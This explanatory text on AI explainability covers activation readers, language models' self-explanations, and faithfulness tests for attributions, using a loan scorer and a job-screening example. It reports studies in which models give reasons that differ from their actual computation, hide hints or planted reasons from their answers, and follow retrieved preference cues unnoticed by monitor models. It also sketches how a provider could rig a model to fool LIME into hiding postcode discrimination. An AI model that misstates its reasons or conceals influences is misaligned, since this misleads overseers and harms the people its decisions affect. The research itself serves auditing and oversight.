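Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another method, the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of single words instead of sentences. The list shows which words the activations make the model more likely to use later. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the list. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. However, the patterns the lens finds account for less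 than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and a reader has to guess how the listed words are related.

### What an applicant would still be missing

Even a perfect description of the activations might not explain a refused loan. Suppose another applicant, Emil, earns 20,000 euros and has no savings and no missed payments. His activations are 2, 0 and 0, the same as the refused applicant's, and he also scores 2. Any true description of those numbers fits both people, so it can't show that one of them missed a payment. It also can't show what each should do next, because Emil needs 2,000 euros more in savings and the other applicant needs 3,000.

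The activations also don't include the decision. The bank refuses both people because it requires a score of 4. If it required only a 2, it would have approved both loans on the same activations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that a faithful explanation should match what the network does at each layer, not just its final output. A text about one layer covers only one step of that process.

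The method is also hard to apply to a credit scorer. The verbalizer can write English because it starts as a copy of a language model, but a network that turns income and savings into a score can't write English, so a copy of it couldn't serve as a verbalizer. A bank could try to train a separate language model to describe the scorer's activations. The bank would need sample descriptions to start the training, and the applicant would depend on a second network that may also need explaining.

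Autoencoders are a better fit where a language model takes part in the decision, for example by screening cover letters for an employer. They may also reveal things the model can't report when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays by people with nine different native languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. It was usually more accurate working from the verbalizer's texts than from the essay itself. If the verbalizer's texts about a rejected cover letter kept mentioning the applicant's native language, an investigator would have a reason to look for discrimination. To find out whether the language affected the outcome, the investigator could rewrite the letter without the phrasing that hints at it and run the model again.

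## Asking a language model why it answered as it did

Unlike the loan network, a language model can answer questions about its own decisions. If an employer uses one to screen job applications, or a benefits office uses one to answer claimants, anyone with access to it can type "Why did you reject this person?" and get a fluent reply in seconds. The reasons a model gives for its own answer are called a self-explanation. A self-explanation is written in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate a list of attributions or a set of activations. But a model can write a convincing reason that had little or nothing to do with its answer.

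### How a model writes its reasons

Most language models, including Anthropic's Claude, write text one word at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one and adds it to the end. It writes a verdict on a job application this way. If the employer then asks for the reason, the model writes its answer the same way, continuing from the application, the verdict and the question. Nothing in this procedure makes it check how it arrived at the verdict.

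A language model can give a sensible reason for a rejection, such as a lack of experience, even if experience played no part in the decision. It learned to write from human text, in which rejections often come with reasons like that.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one version of Claude adds 36 and 59. The network uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other computes only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the one.

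The method Claude describes and the one it uses both give 95, so the correct answer is not evidence that the description is true. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it developed its own way of adding as training adjusted its weights, and no text described that method.

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

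Many models now write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this chain-of-thought reasoning as a separate form of explanation from free-text reasons. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so an explanation can affect the answer only if the model writes the explanation first.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether the model reports this when asked. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of their 50 questions had one item that almost every answer included, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a reason for leaving that item out into the model's reasoning, and let the model continue as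 if it had written the reason itself. Some reasons were extreme, such as a hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| Model | Lists that still included the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Replies that gave the planted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
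| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Without a planted reason, more than 99 percent of the lists included the item, so the words in the reasoning affected the answers. But most of the later replies gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues counted a reply only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. All three models gave the extreme reasons less often than the plausible ones. This is bad for a rejected applicant, who most needs to hear the reasons an employer would be ashamed of.

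An employer should therefore keep the reasoning the model wrote before its decision, and not rely on asking it for reasons later. But that earlier reasoning can be incomplete too.

### How often models mention a hint

Researchers look for gaps in a model's reasoning by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

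*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts earlier results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When training led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

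Young ran a similar test on 12 models, most of them newer. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best, and it also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
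| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Much of the rise since 2025 may come from differences in the tests rather than progress. Young's hints were more blatant than those of Chen and colleagues, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, compared with 39 percent in theirs. The method of judging also affects the result. A second method applied to the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 percent.

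Someone who receives a decision usually sees only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young suspects that models suppress the admission, but they were only asked to select an option, so they may simply have kept their answers short.

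In practice, a screening system may come across a hint in a document it has looked up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models in this situation. Their cues showed what a user would like to hear, for example because the user was politically liberal or conservative. A cue arrived either in the user's message or in a document retrieved by a software tool. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. Gema and colleagues then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

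UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

where:

- CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue.
- VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it.
- UAR is the share of all answers that follow the cue with no such record.

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records this for 80 percent of them, UAR is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, meaning that one answer in ten follows the cue with no record of it in the reasoning.

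In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue was in a retrieved document than when it was in a user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. UAR was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for retrieved documents. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

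Suppose a screening model looks up a manager's old emails, which show a preference for graduates of one university. These results suggest that the model could follow that preference without any sign of it in its reasoning. A second model monitoring the first might not notice. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, score how far each answer catered to a preference. About 71 to 73 percent of the time, it gave a higher score to an answer that had followed a cue than to one that hadn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer added at most two percentage points.

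These three 2026 studies cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hao and colleagues left out closed commercial models because outsiders can't see their reasoning, and an employer that uses such a model may not be able to see it either.

### Whether a self-explanation is an explanation at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a more basic objection. LIME and SHAP, whatever their faults, calculate their numbers from the model's behaviour, whereas a model produces a self-explanation by predicting more words. If it has no access to the weights, activations or training data behind its first answer when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons together may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view the reasons still have no connection to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations"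 because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

As an example of the harm, Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real. Sarkar suggests that when users ask a model to explain itself, it should first state that it can't. It could then offer arguments for and against its answer, which may help users judge the answer.

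A language model can reuse activations from earlier words when it writes later ones, so it can access some information about how it reached an answer. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether models use this information when someone asks about their reasons.

### Evidence that models have some access

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted patterns in Claude's activations and asked Claude about them. To get a pattern for capital letters, for example, Lindsey subtracted the activations for a comparison text from those for a text in capitals. Lindsey then added the difference to Claude's activations and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the pattern and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. They could do this before writing anything that might have let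 them guess the concept.

In another experiment, which comes closer to asking for reasons, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it didn't belong. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a "bread" pattern to the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. What Claude said about its earlier answer therefore depended on earlier activations, the kind of connection Sarkar thought was missing. Even so, Lindsey stresses that failures are still the norm and that Claude may make up many of the details it adds.

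This introspective ability may be stronger than it looks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that an open model, Gemma3-27B, detected planted patterns 10.8 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations behind the model's refusals, detection rose to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. A small trained addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms. However, *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites studies suggesting that models mostly detect that something is unusual, whatever the concept, and can't reliably tell a planted pattern from a change in the input.

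*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report how they weigh the features in a decision, which is closer to explaining a failed application than noticing a planted concept is. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, one of whom was always choosing between flats. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The models never saw these weights, only 50 sample choices per character, much as a loan network learns from past borrowers how heavily to count a missed payment. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, and compared the replies with weights estimated from the models' new choices.

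| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the sample choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations, so 1 would mean that the reports and the real weights rose and fell exactly together. A correlation of 0.5 means the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the real weights, and 0.75 means a little over half. The training in reporting used different characters from the test. It also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The best comparable result for people, who often misjudge their own reasons too, is about 0.8. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe them, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models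 introspect.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict how a different input would have changed its answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then asked it whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, to what. Without special training, the model's replies were completely right 8.9 percent of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change.

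After training on examples, a copy of the model got 83.4 percent right. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1 percent with the same kind of training, so another model can learn much of the skill. The 25-point gap suggests that a model has some advantage in predicting itself. But to make the training examples, Li and colleagues had to remove the hints and record what happened. Someone who can do that can also test an applicant's case directly, and Li and colleagues say people must check self-explanations by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

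### Testing the reason given for a rejected job application

An employer can treat a self-explanation as a hypothesis and test it without any access to activations:

1. Save the application, the instructions, the model version and everything the model wrote.
2. Work out what should happen if the stated reason is true. If the model blamed a missing skill, adding that skill should change the verdict.
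3. Change only that part of the application, and run both versions many times, because the model picks its words partly at random.
4. Do the same for reasons that the model didn't give, starting with any that appear in its earlier reasoning.

Suppose Marta applies for a job as a logistics coordinator, and the employer's language model rejects her. When the employer asks why, the model writes that she has too little experience with scheduling software. Its reasoning before the verdict also mentions, once, that she has been out of work for two years. She was caring for her father. The employer runs four versions of her application 20 times each, with these invented results:

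| Version of the application | Invitations to interview |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 20 |
| Three years of experience with scheduling software added | 3 of 20 |
| Two-year gap removed | 15 of 20 |
| Software experience added and gap removed | 17 of 20 |

Adding the software experience listed as missing in the model's explanation led to one more invitation, which could easily be chance. Removing the gap led to 13 more. The last version makes both changes because the gap alone might have been enough to reject Marta, which would have hidden the effect of her missing experience in the second row. If the missing experience had also counted heavily against her, adding it should have helped a lot once the gap was gone, but the invitations rose only from 15 to 17.

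If the employer removed the gap in Marta's CV by extending her last job to the present, it would also give her two more years of experience. Moving every date two years later avoids this but makes her look two years younger, so the employer would need another version to rule out age.

If the employer sent Marta the model's reason, she might spend months learning the software and then get another rejection. She also wouldn't find out that the time she spent caring for her father had counted against her. Where the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation, the letter would probably also break the law, since it wouldn't describe the procedure the employer actually applied. The employer could instead write: "Our system rejected your application in 18 of 20 runs. When we removed the two-year gap in your work history, it invited you to an interview in 15 of 20." That statement is true whether or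 not the model has access to its own reasons.

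## Testing whether the explanation is true of the network

The language model's stated reason predicted the effect of a change to Marta's application, so her employer could test it. An attribution such as "savings, −2.5" is harder to test because it doesn't predict the result of any particular change. Researchers have proposed several tests for such explanations, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

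### Changing the inputs that are said to matter

In a deletion test, an engineer replaces the applicant's facts with those of a comparison case, starting with the fact that the attribution ranks highest, and records the score after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the score should change quickly. An insertion test starts from the comparison case and restores the applicant's own facts in the same order, and the score should quickly return to the applicant's original score.

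*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) describes both tests on 30 series of sales figures. Masking figures in the attribution's order changed the model's forecast far faster than masking them in random order, and restoring them in the attribution's order also recovered the forecast faster. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects something about the model, but another ranking might do even better.

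The result also depends on what the engineer puts in place of the deleted facts. For the refused loan, the attribution against the typical applicant ranked income last, and the one against the well-paid applicant ranked it first. Here are the scores when an engineer tests both rankings against both comparisons:

| Order of replacement | Using the typical applicant's facts | Using the well-paid applicant's facts |
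|---|---|---|
| Savings, missed payments, income | 2, 4, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 11 |
| Income, missed payments, savings | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 2, 7, 9, 11 |

Each ranking wins the test that uses its own comparison. A bank could therefore make either one look better by choosing the test.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in a network that labels photographs. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the methods' ranking under the deletion test depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels, such as a single colour or random noise. They also proved that the best method can depend on the replacement even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Setting an input to zero removes its weight times its value from the score, so the test favours methods that rank inputs by that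 product. Adding noise to an input changes the score by the weight times the noise, so the test favours methods that rank inputs by weight alone.

Replacing pixels also produces pictures unlike any in the network's training data. If the score drops, the network may have lost important information, or it may just be reacting to a strange picture. Picard and colleagues got more consistent rankings from insertion tests, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from pictures that were still very unusual. None of the standard replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the pictures realistic.

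*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this. A method called ROAR retrains the model on data without the deleted inputs, so that the gaps also appear in its training data, but the retrained model is not the one that made the decision. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with plausible values instead, partly because the shape of a gap can reveal what was in the picture.

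Some researchers check whether the shares add up to the difference between the two scores. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to make the shares add up this way pass automatically. Both attributions for the refused loan pass, although they name different main reasons.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. Heat maps based on plain gradients and those from a method called Grad-CAM changed a lot. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised.

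Those maps looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. Judging by eye could also mislead people about Integrated Gradients. After the researchers randomised several layers, a bird was still recognisable in the method's maps, but so many shares had changed sign that their correlation with the original shares was about zero.

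Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation is the same for a network trained on shuffled labels as for one trained on correct labels, it can't be about the relationship between images and their correct labels. For example, if heat maps of CT scans didn't change after someone retrained the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, the original maps can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

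Researchers still use the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applies a version that measures how much the ranking of pixels changes. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the bare minimum an explanation method must satisfy. A method that calculated the SHAP shares for the refused loan and then reversed every sign would tell the applicant that the missed payment had helped, but it would still pass because its results would depend on the weights.

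### Repeating the explanation on near-identical cases

Applicants who are almost the same should usually get similar explanations. Suppose two people each earn 30,000 euros and have missed one payment, but one has 1,900 euros saved and the other has 2,100. A gradient method assigns savings a score of 0 for the first person and 1 for the second. With the typical applicant as the baseline, the SHAP share for savings changes only from −2.05 to −1.9.

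The gradient method is right both times, although it looks less reliable here. For someone with one missed payment, savings start to count at exactly 2,000 euros, so the jump comes from the network. An engineer can check whether the explainer is causing a jump by running it twice on the same case. If the results differ, as they can with LIME, the network can't be the cause.

A stable explanation can also be false. If a bank blamed every refusal on low income, its explanations would be perfectly stable, even for applicants it refused for other reasons. But stability can make a true explanation more useful. Günther and colleagues show that a reader can learn something about other cases from a gradient if they also know that it stays nearly the same around the applicant.

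### Comparing with a model whose workings are known

Researchers can also test an explainer on a model simple enough that they know the right answer. Suppose the loan score were just I + S − 3M. No fact would then affect how much another one counts, so compared with the typical applicant, the refused applicant's shares must be −1 for income, −3 for savings and −3 for missed payments. An explainer that gave different shares for the same comparison would be wrong.

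SHAP passes this kind of test when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. It returns exactly what each function contributes above or below its average. But neural networks usually combine inputs in more complicated ways, so this result may not hold for them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can't represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It instead gives shares to groups of inputs.

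The toy network shows why groups might help. Giving the refused applicant the typical applicant's savings raises the score by 2 points, and so does removing the missed payment. Doing both raises it by 5. Two shares of −2.5 account for the total, but a reader can't tell from them that the two facts interact.

### Tests that prefer different explanations

In 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega proved that three common tests can each prefer a different explanation of the same output. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, they construct a model with four inputs, each either present or absent, and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing just one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. The tests are:

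- Infidelity: the average of (φⱼ − dⱼ)², where φⱼ is the share of input j and dⱼ is the drop in score when only that input is missing. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency: the drop in score when only the two highest-ranked inputs remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness: the drop in score when the two highest-ranked inputs are missing. Higher is better.

| Shares of the four inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
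|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The best result in each column is in bold. None of the tests is wrong, since each measures something different. Infidelity measures how well the shares predict the effect of removing each input, sufficiency measures whether the top inputs are enough to support the output, and comprehensiveness measures whether the output depends on those inputs. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of shares doesn't specify which of these properties it is meant to describe, so someone has to decide that before testing it.

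Their lending example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with room for two reasons would mention late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the two facts it left out would have removed all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

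A bank can avoid some of this by making statements with an obvious test. To check "With 4,000 euros in savings, you would have got the loan," an engineer changes one number and runs the network once. The result shows whether the sentence is true, but not what the network would decide for any other amount.

### Building a model whose explanations look harmless

An explainer can be wrong by accident, or because a provider designed the model to mislead it. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can develop a model whose explanations always look harmless, as well as several demonstrations that common explainers are easy to fool.

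One well-known trick exploits the unrealistic cases that explainers create. Suppose a bank wants to refuse people from certain postcodes without anyone noticing. Its records include each person's credit limit, balance and percentage of the limit in use. The bank builds a model that first checks whether these three figures agree. If they do, the model considers the postcode; otherwise it uses only income, savings and missed payments. Every genuine applicant passes the check. LIME changes the figures independently, so nearly all its altered copies of an applicant's record fail the check, and its explanation gives the postcode little weight.

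An auditor could expose this by changing only the postcode in a genuine record. But the auditor would have to suspect the postcode and have access to the model. The bank could also counter this test by adding another check, such as whether the postcode matches the town. A deletion test might also miss the trick if it creates the same kind of impossible record.

Models that make the same predictions often have different explanations, so a bank could train many equally accurate networks and keep the one whose reasons look most innocent. Each explanation it gave could be accurate, and the applicant would have no way of knowing about the networks the bank had rejected.

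### What an explanation rules out

People use explanations to draw conclusions about other cases, such as their own next application. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation gives them any basis for this, even when the provider is honest and the calculation is exact. They compare two sets of models:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

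where:

- F is the set of all models that the bank might be using, as far as the reader knows.
- f is the bank's actual model and x₀ is the applicant's case.
- E(f, x₀) is the explanation of the model's output for that case.

F_predict contains every model that would have given this applicant the same score. F_explain contains those that would also have had the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other applicants, there is some chance that the models in F_explain could produce fewer patterns of scores than the models in F_predict. If there is no such chance, the reader learns nothing from the explanation about how the model treats those other applicants.

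Whether an explanation is informative depends on how much the reader already knows about the model. Some of the results concern decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions it can use for one case.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient is limited in size and can't change too fast |
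| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Rule that covers similar cases but has exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any smooth function | The tree has a limited depth |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that the shares depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that have at least one value in common with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore single out any finite number of people who have no values in common with the applicant and give them any scores, without changing the shares. Günther and colleagues also prove that if one explanation of a given type is uninformative for these unrestricted models, so is any finite number of explanations of that type.

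Two kinds of explanation are informative for trees of any depth. One is a rule without exceptions, such as "We refuse everyone who earns 30,000 euros or less, has less than 4,000 euros saved and has missed a payment." The other is a counterfactual with a guarantee that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Either one lets a reader work out the decision for a whole range of cases.

### The same letter from two different networks

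Suppose the bank deletes the unit h3 from the toy network, so the score is just h1 + h2. The refused applicant could get exactly the same letter:

| | Original network | Without h3 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 2, refused | 2, refused |
| Shares of income, savings and missed payments, against the typical applicant | −1, −2.5, −2.5 | −1, −2.5, −2.5 |
| The same shares, against the well-paid applicant | −5, −1.5, −2.5 | −5, −1.5, −2.5 |
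| Score with 4,000 euros saved | 4, approved | 4, approved |
| Score with 9,000 euros saved | 3, refused | 9, approved |

The first four rows don't change because h3 is zero for savings up to 6,000 euros, and the calculations behind those rows use savings of at most 4,000 euros. The applicant can't tell from the letter which network the bank uses. Someone who saved 9,000 euros to be safe would get the loan under one network but not the other.

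This pair of networks illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that the letter is uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. A letter is uninformative in that sense only if it leaves every pattern of scores for other applicants possible. Even an informative explanation may not distinguish the two networks. For example, the rule about people with less than 4,000 euros saved is true of both.

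An explanation that covers a wider range can distinguish the original network from the one without h3. If LIME varies this applicant's savings from 0 to 10,000 euros with equal weights, the slope is about 0.15 for the original and 0.87 without h3. A statement of how far the bank's advice holds would also distinguish them.

Günther and colleagues don't conclude that explanations are useless. An engineer looking for bugs can treat an attribution as a hint and check it. Their results are about data in tables. They consider informativeness necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

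### Why the sign of a share can mislead

An applicant who reads that savings counted in their favour will probably think that saving more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which meet two conditions. The shares given to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its baseline output. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share also equals what its own function contributes to that difference.

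Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a small increase in savings would raise the score or lower it. Let p be their chance of being right when the answer is "raise", and q their chance when it is "lower", each for the model that makes the question hardest. If the model can be flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, then

p + q ≤ 1

An attribution can't guarantee a better answer than a coin toss about the model's behaviour near the applicant. This is because, for any share an attribution gives a feature and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. The shares depend partly on how the model scores cases far from the applicant, and a model can change there without changing nearby.

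In the toy network, someone with an income of 30,000 euros, 7,000 euros saved and one missed payment scores 5. Their savings have a share of +1 compared with the typical applicant, but saving another 1,000 euros would lower their score to 4.

The theorem covers the worst case, so real networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower an input, and at detecting whether the network was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

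They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. If an applicant asks whether more savings would help, the bank can compute the score for each amount of savings from 0 to 20,000 euros and doesn't need an attribution.

### Why a simpler model must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model that someone could use in place of the original. Rao measures complexity by K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs as f. For an explanation g and a fixed constant c, the theorem is:

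if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

If f and g agreed on every input, the short program for g would also be a program for f. But f would then have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible, so f and g must differ on at least one input.

The network without h3 is a simpler model that matches the original exactly for people with up to 6,000 euros saved and is wrong for everyone with more. Rao's theorem doesn't show where or how often an explanation fails, and it allows a simple explanation to be accurate within a limited range. The theorem also doesn't imply that every short sentence is false, because a sentence such as "Your missed payment lowered your score" isn't a substitute for the network.

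A network with a billion weights also isn't necessarily complex in this sense. It might have learned something that a short program could compute, but no general method can find the length of the shortest program that computes it.

### Using a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations, which she calls "misleading and often wrong". An explanation that doesn't match the original model perfectly may be wrong about a particular person, and one that did match perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Rudin therefore wants organisations to use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points.

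For data in tables, the difference in accuracy between readable models and unreadable ones is often small. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. On records from Florida, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition using the HELOC credit records, Rudin and colleagues entered a readable model that did about as well as neural networks.

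The case is much weaker for images and language, where neural networks have a large advantage. It is also unclear how well a readable model would do on data like PRAGMA's, which consists of long histories of banking events rather than a few columns in a table.

Changing the model also changes who gets a loan. Suppose the bank replaces the toy network with a points card:

- one point for every 10,000 euros of income
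- one point for every 1,000 euros saved, up to six points
- three points off for each missed payment
- four points needed for a loan

The refused applicant gets 1 point and is still refused. Ana and Ben get 4 each and keep their loans. Carla gets 3, so the bank would refuse her, while the person with 9,000 euros saved would get 6 points and a loan. Before the bank claims that it needs the network, it should compare both models with the repayment records of past borrowers to find out whether these changes make its decisions worse.

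A readable model solves the problem of faithfulness because the applicant can see the actual rule, but seeing the rule doesn't justify it. A list of several thousand rules would be readable only in theory.

### Simplified explanations as scientific models

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that a simplified explanation need not be a mere rationalisation. Scientists often understand things through models they know are partly false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules didn't attract one another. A more complicated equation is more accurate, but a student who learns the simple law still understands something real about gases.

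Fleisher argues that LIME can work in the same way. It is simple enough to grasp, it sets unimportant factors to zero so that people can ignore them, and it focuses on small changes to one person's case. These features also make LIME differ from the network, so differing from the network doesn't by itself mean that LIME fails to give understanding.

But a simplified model deserves this trust only if it makes accurate predictions within known limits. Fleisher accepts that explainers which disagree or are easy to manipulate may often fail to do this currently, and claims only that nothing rules out success in principle. That claim is compatible with Rao's theorem, because a model that is wrong in some cases can be right in the cases where people use it. It fits less well with Günther and colleagues' results. An applicant who gets a list of shares usually doesn't know how far it applies, whereas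 physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops being accurate.

The reply is convincing for an engineer who wants to know what a network relies on and can test the answer. It also holds for an applicant who wants a rough idea of what mattered, if the bank has checked the explanation and states its limits. For example, the bank could leave h3 out of its description of the toy network and add that the description holds for savings up to 6,000 euros.

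The reply doesn't cover someone who suspects the bank of hiding its real reasons. Unlike a gas, a network can be designed by the bank to make a false explanation look right. The bank's simplified account is part of what this person wants to check, so they need evidence chosen by someone other than the bank.

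## Writing the explanation in plain language and checking that it is understood

An attribution or a counterfactual can pass every test and still become false when someone puts it into words for the applicant. For example, "savings, −2.5" can fairly be written as "Your savings took 2.5 points off your score, compared with a typical applicant". "Your savings are too low for you to repay safely" sounds like a friendlier version, but it doesn't mean the same thing.

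The friendlier sentence claims that low savings lead people to default, but the network learned only a pattern in the records of past borrowers. People in insecure jobs may save less and also repay less often, in which case the low savings themselves contribute little to default. Günther and colleagues count this among the common misreadings of SHAP. Readers take its shares for facts about how things are related in real life, when the shares describe the model.

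A writer can also give the network reasons that it doesn't have. "Our system was concerned about your missed payment" describes a worry, but the toy network only subtracted the missed payment from the income and twice the missed payment from the savings. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that current explanations mostly describe how a system works, while the people affected also need a justification. Describing the arithmetic as concern seems to give them a justification when nobody has provided one. If the bank has a good reason for counting missed payments, the letter should give it as the bank's reason, along with the repayment records that support it.

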